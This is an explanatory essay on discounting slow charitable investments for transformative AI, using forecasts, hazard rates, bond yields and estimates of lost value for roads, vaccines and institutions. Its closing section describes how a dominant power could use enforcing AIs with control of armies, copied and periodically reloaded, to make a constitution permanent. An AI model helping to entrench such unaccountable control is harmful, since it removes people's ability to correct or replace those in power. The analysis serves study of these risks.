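# Transformative AI and the value of long-term investment in other causes

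## The argument, its terms and the forecasts it rests on

Much of the work done to improve the world takes years or decades to produce its benefits. A child who starts school this year will use that education at work from about 2040 until the 2080s. A vaccine project begun in a laboratory today may reach its first patients in fifteen or twenty years. But some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to remake the economy within years or a few decades. If they are right, these investments will mature in a world very different from the one their planners expected, and some of the planners' goals may by then be impossible or unnecessary. The question of how much to discount the investments for this possibility has come up mostly among philanthropists, especially in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and time do the most good.

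Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on AI's actual effects, so a system that outperformed every human expert but sat unused would not qualify. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, and someone with "short timelines" puts much of that probability in the next few years. Fast interventions, such as pain relief for a dying patient, deliver their benefit within about a year. Slow interventions deliver it over many years; schooling, for example, costs money now and raises earnings for decades.

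With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may arrive soon.
2. Many investments that people make now deliver most of their benefit after that date.
3. Once transformative AI has arrived, those later benefits will be lost, or nobody will need them.
4. So those investments are worth less today than they would otherwise be.

Premise 2 is almost true by definition, given the meaning of "slow" and a near enough date. The disagreement is over premises 1 and 3, and over how large a reduction "less" means.

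Suppose, as a made-up example, that a sum of money buys either 5 units of benefit this year through pain relief or 1 unit a year for twenty years through schooling. Without transformative AI, schooling is better, by 20 units to 5. If AI is certain to arrive after three years and cancel all later benefits, schooling yields 3 units and pain relief is better. But if there is only an even chance of this, schooling's expected yield is 11.5 units (half of 3 plus half of 20), still more than double that of pain relief. A donor would have to be about 88% sure that AI will both arrive that early and cancel all later benefits before pain relief became the better choice. Schooling also yields 11.5 units if AI is certain to arrive after three years but removes only half of the later benefit. In either case, a donor can accept the argument, lower their estimate of schooling's value by more than two fifths,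 and still have reason to prefer it to pain relief.

### Lost, or no longer needed

Premise 3 runs together two claims that have little in common apart from their effect on the sum.

In what we can call the loss version of the argument, nothing done now will matter after transformative AI arrives. Either humanity is extinct, or the change is so complete that present actions make no difference to the later world. A commenter under the forum post *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* works through the extinction case. Someone who is at least 99% sure that AI will kill everyone can fund technical research on making AI safe, fund attempts at a worldwide moratorium, or accept death and give to charities that improve welfare in the near term. Those charities then look rather good, because the donor no longer expects a long future that the money could benefit instead.

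In the redundancy version of the argument, AI solves the problem anyway. If a laboratory's vaccine is due in 2045 but AI-run research delivers an equally good one in 2035, the laboratory's vaccine adds no benefit, but no patient is worse off. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes similar reasoning. A secondary reason it gives for spending faster is the expectation that safe transformative AI could reduce the need for global health giving.

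Both versions of the argument eliminate the laboratory's late benefit, but they have different effects on the value of a bed net that keeps a two-year-old from dying of malaria this year. If everyone dies in 2036, the net gives the child ten more years of life. If AI has cured most diseases by 2036, the child gets an ordinary lifetime or better. Applying one "AI discount" to both the laboratory and the net would therefore be a large mistake. A donor who gives the loss version a 10% chance and the redundancy version 40% should cut the laboratory's late benefit by half, but the value of the net by less than a tenth.

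When AI makes some work redundant, it can also make other work more valuable. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives an example from his own field, funding alternatives to animal protein. If AI is about to speed up the science of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, then advocacy on policy and regulation becomes more valuable, because a working product still needs approval before it can be sold. On the loss version, the same advocacy is worth nothing after the arrival date. Conrad's conclusion is about which grants to make within a cause, and he does not tell funders to give up on work just because it is slow.

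### Four worlds after arrival

Whether premise 3 holds, and in which version, depends on what the world is like after transformative AI. Four rough cases cover most of what people have in mind: catastrophe, shared abundance, abundance that reaches few people, and slow change.

The loss version of the argument applies most naturally to catastrophe, but even there it fits imperfectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts this chance at 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of people would leave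 nine tenths alive, and they would need clinics and harvests at least as badly as before. Sudden extinction would be one such catastrophe, so the experts cannot consistently consider it more likely than catastrophe as a whole. Someone who accepts these figures and rests the loss version on extinction alone would therefore mark down the value of long-term investments by at most a tenth this century.

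The case for redundancy is strongest in a world of shared abundance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a world in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His central guess is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. He doesn't expect a larger speedup because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on others. The essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and Amodei, whose company sells the technology, acknowledges that his estimates are guesses. Even on his account, AI would take five to ten years from the day it exists to deliver this progress, so an investment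 that pays off within those years would not be redundant when it does.

Abundance may also fail to spread beyond the countries that produce it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development* (2026) that AI could ease the burdens of disease and poor harvests in low- and middle-income countries while also strengthening extractive governments and closing off low-wage manufacturing, the most reliable route out of poverty so far. The argument draws on development economics, with little direct evidence yet on AI itself. Still, the redundancy version holds only if abundance does reach the people a programme serves. A commenter in the discussion *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* wants to see concrete social and legal changes before assuming that the gains would reach poor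 beneficiaries quickly. If they don't, a rural clinic will remain just as necessary after transformative AI arrives.

In a world of slow change, AI spreads roughly as electricity did. This view is called "AI as normal technology", after an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Someone who holds it can still believe that AI will keep improving and eventually change almost everything. The view is about the diffusion lag, the time between when a technology exists and when a given population uses it. Firms have to reorganise around a new tool, regulators have to approve it, and people have to learn when to trust it. Greater capability shortens some of these steps but not others. On this view, there is no date at which AI arrives and the benefits of other long-term investments stop. Schooling, for example, pays off over the same decades in which AI spreads, so an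 analyst should revise the expected wages year by year instead of cutting them off.

Amodei thinks it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, but the slow view doesn't claim that. He also expects physical experiments and social factors to hold AI back at first, so he disagrees with the slow view about how soon those limits will ease. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* appeals to financial markets, where he thinks even the optimists price AI as a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet. Those prices are some evidence of what investors believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen. They may also become outdated, since Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists the leading AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth among the reasons its writer now expects transformative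 AI sooner.

### What the forecasts date

The main forecasts all give dates for events that might lead to transformative AI, rather than for transformative AI as defined above, and these events are far apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 survey, in which the institute asked when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting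 group, uses a much earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the median date of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, and a later summer update gives the probabilities of his colleague Brendan Halstead.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
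|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
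| Conrad | "AGI/TAI" | At least 50% within one to six years |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which they give only an 80% chance. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it uses group medians. The panelists also forecast when other panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, which is not quite the same as forecasting when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword an earlier result for 2030 because of this difference, as readers' comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

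The AI Futures dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Yet the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel sees a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The arrival of an Automated Coder is also an event inside one firm. Conrad discusses AGI and transformative AI together and cites the shorter timelines of Kokotajlo's group as evidence, so a hurried reader could mistakenly apply a date for automated programming to premise 1.

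The closest thing to a forecast of transformative AI comes from another question to the same panel, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The answers use a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute experts gave a 35% probability to level 8 (for example, electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). Where the industrial revolution belongs on this scale is a matter of judgement, so it is unclear whether level 8 counts as transformative. If it does, the experts' probability of transformative AI by 2040 is 70%; if only levels 9 and 10 count, it is 35%. Both numbers are high enough for premise 1. However, level 8 received the highest probability, and someone who sees AI as a normal technology would also choose that level. Reaching it by 2040 would still be fast, since electricity took more than fourteen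 years to have that much impact.

### Why forecasters disagree

Some of the spread comes from inputs that nobody can yet measure well. For example, the simplest model in the AI Futures Project's summer update uses coding uplift, *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. *u* − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. But estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, to the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey. If uplift is 1.04 today, the wait is about 44 months. If it is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, the wait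 is about 42 months. Neither change is unreasonable, and each would delay the forecast date by nearly two years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements in method moved the group's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than any new evidence had. Three months later Kokotajlo moved his median again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such revisions are to his credit as a forecaster, but they also make the latest figure a risky basis for a ten-year budget.

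Forecasters also disagree about what the evidence shows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is about how much test scores tell us about progress towards human-level AI, and further rises in the scores will not settle it. Some people who expect long timelines still worry about AI. *Views on when AGI comes* discusses a technology that could kill everyone, doubts that it will come very soon, and calls for people to prepare for worlds where it is 20 or 50 years off.

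The panel has a mixed record so far. In the spring, its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This suggests the experts somewhat underestimate how fast capabilities improve, but it is weak evidence about diffusion, on which the slow view mainly rests.

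Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. A donor who adopts a single forecaster's timeline therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty. Including the disagreement gives a wide distribution, in which arrival before 2035 and arrival after 2060 are both plausible, and the donor has to decide what a school or a laboratory is worth across that whole range.

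## Turning an arrival date into a discount rate

Economists have long had to value benefits that some event may cut short at an unknown date. They usually turn a forecast of that date into a hazard rate, λ, the probability per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. They then add part or all of λ to the ordinary discount rate, δ, depending on how much the event would destroy.

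### The hazard in ordinary discounting

A government that cuts emissions today pays now for benefits that come much later, and it needs a yearly rate at which to mark those benefits down. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, splits this rate into two parts:

δ = time discount rate + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The term ηg marks down future money because its recipients will probably be better off than we are, while the time discount rate marks down later well-being simply because it comes later.

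Small differences in these numbers matter a great deal over a century. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, set η at 1 and the time discount rate at 0.1% a year. The economist William Nordhaus also set η at 1 but used a time discount rate of 3%. With consumption growing at 1.3% a year, their full rates are 1.4% and 4.3%. Dasgupta calculates that a loss a hundred years away counts for 17 times less at Nordhaus's rate than at the Stern Review's. He traces their disagreement about how urgently to cut emissions to their different time discount rates.

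The Stern Review discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year because humanity may go extinct, which would leave nobody to benefit from a stable climate. It otherwise gives people born later the same weight as people alive today. A constant risk of extinction works exactly like a constant discount rate. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance that humanity survives for t years is e^(−λt), which shrinks by the same percentage every year.

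Extinction risks that sound very different over a century can correspond to similar yearly rates. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%. A 1 in 6 chance corresponds to a yearly rate λ of about 0.18%, since e^(−100λ) must equal 5/6. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.18% lowers the value of a benefit a century away by only about 8%.

The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, includes a separate term, L, for risks of this kind in its discount rate. According to *A formula for success* (2020), by the economics consultancy Oxera, the Treasury adds L to time preference and a growth term to get 3.5% a year for projects of up to 30 years. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) calls L "changing life chances". Before adding the risk of extinction from AI to an official rate, a donor should check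 whether a term like L already covers it, to avoid counting it twice.

### Only the lost share enters the rate

Transformative AI may end only some of an investment's benefits, whereas extinction would end them all. *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1981) works out how to handle such a partial loss. It considers the owner of a resource such as oil, which an invention such as nuclear fusion may one day replace. The invention would lower the resource's price from p to p̂.

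The owner can sell now and put the money in a bond at interest rate r, or hold the resource for a short time θ. With probability λθ the invention comes during that time, and the owner has something worth p̂. Otherwise the price rises by some amount Δp. If owners care only about the average outcome, the market settles where holding and selling are equally good:

λθ·p̂ + (1 − λθ)(p + Δp) = (1 + rθ)·p

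Subtract p from both sides, divide by θ, and let θ shrink towards zero. The product of λθ and Δp becomes negligible, and the yearly growth rate of the price has to be

r + λ(1 − p̂/p)

The fraction p̂/p is the share of value that survives the invention, so the discount rate rises only by λ times the share that is lost. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, λ is 3.8%, and the invention would cut the price from 100 to 60. The owner then needs a return of 4% plus 40% of 3.8%, or about 5.5% a year. If the invention would make the resource worthless, the owner needs 7.8%. If it would not change the price, 4% is enough.

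Adding the whole of λ is correct when the invention makes the oil worthless, a case Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had analysed in 1974. It is also correct for a consumer who may die at any time and does not want to leave money to heirs, a case the economist Menahem Yaari studied. But Dasgupta and Stiglitz warn that adding all of λ is legitimate only when p̂/p is negligible. They also show that a constant hazard need not give a constant rate. As the oil runs down, its price rises, but its price after the invention can never exceed the cost of the substitute. The owner therefore stands to lose a growing share of the oil's value, so the required return rises towards r + λ.

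The same reasoning applies to a charity's work. Consider a programme that yields one unit of benefit a year for ever. At a discount rate of 4%, this is worth 25 units today. If AI's arrival ends the benefit and λ is 3.8%, the programme is worth 1/(δ + λ), or 12.8 units, which is 51% of 25. So about half of the programme's value comes from the years before AI arrives and half from the years after. The share lost at arrival, ℓ, applies only to the half that comes after. The share of the original value that the programme keeps is therefore

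(δ + (1 − ℓ)λ) / (δ + λ)

This makes the programme worth 51% of its value without AI if AI removes the whole yearly benefit (ℓ = 1), 76% if AI removes half the benefit (ℓ = 0.5), and 149% if AI doubles the benefit (ℓ = −1).

Adding ℓλ to the discount rate is inaccurate because it treats AI as if it could arrive repeatedly, changing the benefit by the same proportion each time. AI arrives only once, and the benefit then continues at its new level. With ℓ = 0.5, meaning AI halves the benefit, this shortcut gives a rate of 5.9% and a share kept of 68%, which is too low. The error is much larger when AI increases the benefit. With ℓ = −1, the rate falls to 0.2%, and the programme seems to be worth twenty times its original value instead of one and a half times.

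AI also matters more to donors with a lower ordinary discount rate. At Stern's 1.4%, a lasting benefit that ends when AI arrives keeps only 27% of its value, because much more of that value lay in the distant future. The argument therefore lowers valuations most for people who care most about future generations. The loss also depends on when the benefit occurs. With δ at 4% again and total loss at arrival, a benefit that starts now and runs for twenty years keeps 74% of its value, but one that starts in twenty years and lasts forever keeps only 24%.

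When a benefit is money, ℓ should account for how rich the recipients become. If AI makes a family ten times richer and η is 1, an extra pound of wages is worth a tenth as much to them, so ℓ is 0.9 even if schooling raises their wages by as many pounds as before. If AI makes them poorer, the extra pound is worth more and ℓ can be negative. Dasgupta makes the same point about discount rates in general: the right rate is −2% if consumption falls by 1% a year, η is 2 and there is no time discounting.

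### Forecasts as hazards

A median date T years away corresponds to a constant hazard λ of ln(2)/T, or about 0.69/T. The 3.8% in the examples above gives an even chance that the event happens within a little over 18 years.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects several arrival dates for AI that could do every economically valuable task better than humans. The table below lists three of them, along with the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of a roughly 40% chance that experts will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. It treats the three dates as medians and counts all years from 2026. The last two columns give the share of a lasting benefit's value that remains when δ is 4%.

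| Forecast | Hazard per year | Value kept if ℓ = 1 | Value kept if ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website: 2032 | 12% | 26% | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares computing power with the human brain: 2040 | 5.0% | 45% | 72% |
| Survey of AI researchers: 2047 | 3.3% | 55% | 77% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 40% by 2050 | 2.1% | 65% | 83% |

The highest hazard is more than five times the lowest. If AI removes the whole benefit, a donor who trusts Metaculus should value the programme at well under half as much as a donor who trusts the panel. If AI removes only half of the benefit, the gap is much smaller, because even the earliest arrival could not remove more than that half. For many investments, then, a donor would learn more from a better estimate of ℓ than from another forecast of λ.

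Growiec and Prettner also list 2027, which even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the sources for that date, now considers too early. The rows in the table give dates for different events, so the hazard of transformative AI itself could be higher or lower than the hazards listed there.

### How the discount becomes too large

Few forecasters believe the hazard is constant, although assuming so is convenient. Brendan Halstead's forecasts for the Automated Coder (60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035) imply a hazard of about 28% a year from October 2026 until 2030 and about 14% a year for the next five years. Extending the 28% rate to 2035 would give a 10% chance of no Automated Coder by then, half Halstead's own figure of 20%. The panel's forecasts imply a hazard that rises from about 1.7% a year until 2039 to about 2.6% a year from then until 2050, so a single rate fitted to 2050 is too high for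 the years just ahead.

Another shortcut is to choose one date and plan as if AI will arrive then. Dasgupta and Stiglitz prove that, in their resource problem, no single date leads to the same plan as an uncertain arrival date. Owners who know when a substitute for the resource will arrive plan to run out on a known day, but if they don't know, they must always keep some in reserve because the substitute may still be missing when they need it. A discount rate that changes over time can reproduce this behaviour.

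Assuming a single arrival date for AI leads a donor to undervalue mainly the investments whose benefits start late. With λ at 3.8%, the median arrival is about 18 years away. If AI would make a vaccine redundant, a donor who assumes that date will see no value in a laboratory whose vaccine is due in 20 years, even though there is a 47% chance that AI will not have arrived by then. The donor will also overvalue benefits in the next 18 years, because AI could arrive sooner. For a constant, lasting benefit, the two mistakes nearly cancel, and the donor estimates that 52% of its value remains after the discount, when the correct figure is 51%. Using the mean arrival date of 26 years instead of the median gives 65%, so the discount is too small.

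Averaging hazard rates makes the discount too large whenever the forecaster is unsure of the rate. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The chance of no arrival in thirty years is 74% at the low rate and 5% at the high one, which averages to 40%. Averaging the rates first, to 5.5%, gives a chance of only 19%. A lasting benefit that ends at arrival keeps 54% of its value when calculated correctly, but 42% when calculated with the averaged rate.

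The averaged rate fails because each year without transformative AI is evidence that the hazard is low. In this example, thirty years without it would raise the probability of the 1% rate from a half to 94%. The donor's effective hazard would therefore fall from 5.5% to about 1.6% by year thirty, even though neither of the two possible rates changes. The forecasts in the table can be combined in the same way. Giving the Metaculus and panel hazards a probability of one half each yields a 28% chance of no arrival in thirty years, while using the average of the two hazards yields 13%.

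Martin Weitzman similarly argued that if we don't know the right overall discount rate, we should average the values that different rates give to a future benefit, not the rates themselves. Suppose that Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 4.3% are equally likely to be right. For a benefit a century away, averaging the two discounted values is equivalent to using a single rate of about 2%, whereas the average of the rates is 2.85%. For more distant benefits, the effective rate falls towards 1.4%, because the value discounted at 4.3% shrinks to almost nothing and nearly all of the average comes from the value discounted at 1.4%.

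The Green Book's rate also declines. It is 3.5% for the first 30 years and then falls on a schedule that Oxera described in a 2002 report. A rate can fall because of slowing growth as well as uncertainty. In Dasgupta's example, growth slows gradually from 2% to zero, so with η at 2 the discount rate falls from 4% to zero. For hazards, though, the case for a declining rate rests only on averaging probabilities of survival, which requires no economic theory.

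Donors often estimate the hazard λ and the loss ℓ separately, which can understate the discount because early arrival and severe loss may go together. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a much higher chance of AI catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Suppose AI is equally likely to have a 10% hazard and destroy the whole benefit or to have a 1% hazard and leave it intact. The benefit then keeps 64% of its value on average, compared with 77% if the same hazards and losses were independent. A donor who expects fast AI to be more dangerous can avoid this error by calculating the value in each scenario before averaging.

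### What bond markets expect

Bond investors face a similar problem, since they lend money now and are repaid in ten or thirty years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that we can use these investors' behaviour to forecast AI. If investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would see no point in saving. If they expected it to make everyone rich, they would want to spend some of that wealth early, because extra money would be worth less to them later. Either way, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to attract lenders. In the terms used above, a bond has an ℓ close to 1 whether AI goes well or badly.

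The effect should be large, because Chow and colleagues are considering extreme events, either human extinction or growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30% growth, consumption would be nearly fourteen times higher after ten years, and with η at 1 an extra pound would be worth about a fourteenth as much as it is now.

"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" tests whether growth and interest rates move together, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These overlapping periods are not independent observations, and the oldest of the four series begins only in 1985, so the paper also compares rates with professional forecasters' growth expectations and with bursts of valuable patents. For a broader set of 89 countries, it uses surveys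 of expected inflation to calculate real rates from ordinary bonds. These results support a link in normal times, but none of these countries had growth anywhere near 30%.

In the forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, leans towards the first reading. It reports a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 and a thirty-year rate of 1.6%, and treats the one-year figure as incompatible with AGI in the next twenty years. But the thirty-year rate is the relevant one, because a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect to happen within a year and need not be affected by a boom or catastrophe in 2040.

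In 2023 the thirty-year rate was 1.6%. On Stern's assumptions, ordinary growth and time discounting account for 1.4 percentage points of that, which leaves 0.2 points a year for AI risk, or about a 6% chance over thirty years. On Nordhaus's assumptions, the rate should have been 4.3% even with no AI. Because reasonable versions of the theory differ by almost three percentage points on what the rate would be without AI, the low rate is weak evidence for any particular hazard. It is better evidence against the most extreme views, since the rate could hardly have been 1.6% if investors had expected, for example, an extinction hazard of 10% a year.

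Later replies question whether AI would raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. AI might bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If money in 2045 can buy a cure for dementia, many people will want to save for it, and a pound then may be worth more to them than a pound today.

In the economist Caleb Maresca's models, transformative AI can either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the amount of AI labour a household will control depends on its wealth, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. This pushes up interest rates, even though nobody ends up with a larger share than they would have had anyway. His later paper models an economy where AI automates most human labour and people differ from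 one another. According to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets can fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This might happen because workers who expect to lose their wages have a strong reason to save, however fast the economy is growing, so a safe bond has a negative ℓ for them.

Recent market data fit falling rates better than rising ones. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from four AI laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer releases, they found the same pattern and a fall in corporate bond yields.

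Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, describe the conventional interpretation of that earlier result, that the releases disappointed investors and lowered their hopes for growth. They doubt that this fully explains the result, and the newer data give them some support. The falls in yields were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast, so disappointment is a poor explanation. Thirty events are still a small sample, even with the small-sample tests that Andrews and Farboodi used. And although a fall in yields after a release shows that investors changed their minds about something, we can't infer from it what probability they give to transformative AI. If good news about AI can lower yields, we also can't conclude from a low yield that investors expect AI to arrive late.

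Donors should therefore be careful about using bond yields as their own discount rate. Dasgupta shows that the market return on investment is the right rate for public projects only in an economy that already uses its resources as well as possible. Yields may also already reflect expectations about AI. If fear of extinction has raised the yield, a donor who adds λ counts that risk twice. If workers' worries about their wages have lowered it, the donor starts from a rate that is too low. Building δ from time preference and the growth one would expect without AI, and putting everything AI might change into λ and ℓ, is safer.

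## Which investments keep their value after the transition

Donors can get λ from forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but nobody publishes ℓ, the share of an investment's value lost when AI arrives. This share varies, so donors have to estimate it for each investment. The answers to four questions largely determine the estimate.

1. Will the asset still exist, physically or legally?
2. Will people still need what it provides?
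3. Would AI have supplied the same thing anyway, and how long after arrival?
4. Does the asset change how the transition itself goes?

A donor can combine the answers into one number. Let *s* be the probability that the asset survives arrival, *v* the value of what it then provides compared with its value before, and *u* the share of that value that AI would not have supplied anyway. Let *g* be any extra benefit the asset brings by changing the transition, as a multiple of its ordinary yearly benefit. Then

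ℓ = 1 − (s × v × u + g)

The bracket is the share of the benefit that remains. It can exceed 1 if the asset becomes more useful, in which case ℓ is negative. If the asset starts to do harm, *g* is negative and ℓ can exceed 1.

The timing in question 3 matters because AI will rarely supply a substitute as soon as AI arrives. Suppose a road has twenty years of use left when AI arrives, and AI-run construction would have built an equally good one ten years later. At a discount rate of 4%, the first ten years account for 60% of the road's remaining value, so *u* is 0.6. Here ℓ is an average over the road's remaining life.

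The answers also depend on what kind of world follows the transition. If humanity goes extinct, *s* is zero for everything, and only investments that change the chance of extinction have an effect to count. If AI spreads slowly, it has no single point of arrival at which to apply ℓ. The estimates below therefore cover the two remaining worlds, one where everyone shares the abundance and one where it reaches few people.

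### Six cases

Suppose a poor family uses a cash transfer to buy a metal roof. If AI later makes the family ten times richer, the roof still keeps out the rain, but ℓ is 0.9, as it was for the extra wages from schooling. If AI instead lowers their income by a fifth, each pound matters 1.25 times as much and ℓ is −0.25.

A road holds its value better in a rich world. Travellers who earn more will pay more to save an hour, but each pound matters less to them, and with η at 1 the two effects cancel. The road then loses value only through the chance that someone would have built it later anyway, and ℓ is 0.4. Where the abundance doesn't arrive, a road's value depends mostly on where it leads. A road to a hospital keeps its value, but a road to a garment factory loses most of it if automation closes the factory.

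Vaccination keeps its value well because the diseases that infants are vaccinated against are most dangerous in the first years of life, so much of the benefit comes early. If AI takes five to ten years to transform medicine, as Amodei expects, a child who is a baby when transformative AI arrives will have passed most of the danger before a better treatment exists. An ℓ of about 0.2 seems reasonable.

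How much value a trained workforce keeps depends almost entirely on the diffusion lag. If machines can replace a nurse five years after transformative AI arrives, and she had thirty years left to work, her training keeps 26% of its remaining value and ℓ is 0.74. If her country's hospitals take twenty years to adopt the machines, ℓ is 0.21. An accountant's skills would probably lose their value sooner, since software can do the work without a body.

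A social norm can last without funding or buildings, but it is only useful while the situations it covers still occur. A norm against bribing clerks achieves little once software issues the permits. A more general norm, that officials must explain their decisions to the public, could influence the rules people write for the software.

The sixth case, a constitution or a regulator, has the widest range. The numbers in the table illustrate the assumptions above and are not measurements.

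| Investment | Survives? | Still needed? | Would AI supply it anyway? | Shapes the transition? | ℓ if all share the abundance | ℓ if it reaches few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer, spent on a roof | Yes | Much less by a rich family | No separate effect | No | 0.9 | −0.25 to 0 |
| Road | Yes, with upkeep | Yes, if people still travel that way | After about ten years | No | 0.4 | 0 to nearly 1 |
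| Vaccination | Yes | Yes, in early childhood | After five to ten years | No | 0.2 | About 0 |
| Trained nurse | Yes | Yes | After five to twenty years | Rarely | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Social norm | Uncertain | If it is general enough | Unlikely | Possibly | Below 0 to 1 | Below 0 to 1 |
| Constitution or regulator | Uncertain | Often more than before | Possibly, through later reform | Possibly a great deal | Below 0 to above 1 | Below 0 to above 1 |

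### Laws and agencies

Few governments in history have lasted long. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) discusses four reasons. Soldiers or citizens rebel. Foreign powers intervene, as when the Allies defeated Hitler's Reich after twelve years, though he meant it to last a thousand. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want something different. New technology favours new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

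Transformative AI could at first make such upheavals more frequent. Finnveden and colleagues think it would speed up technological progress and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power, so a single year might bring a great deal of turmoil. Even in a peaceful transition, a law can stop working because the facts it relied on have changed. A minimum wage does nothing for someone whose job a machine has taken, and a health service that depends on payroll taxes loses income when wages fall.

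Later, the same technology could remove all four causes of collapse. AI systems don't age, and loyal machines could replace soldiers who might rebel. A society that had already made every important discovery would face no more shocks from new technology, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a power could make a constitution permanent. It would build an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, give that AI authority over the army and police (or the machines that do their work), and store copies in many places. From time to time it would reload the original copy to check that the enforcing AIs still had the same goal. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way if each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

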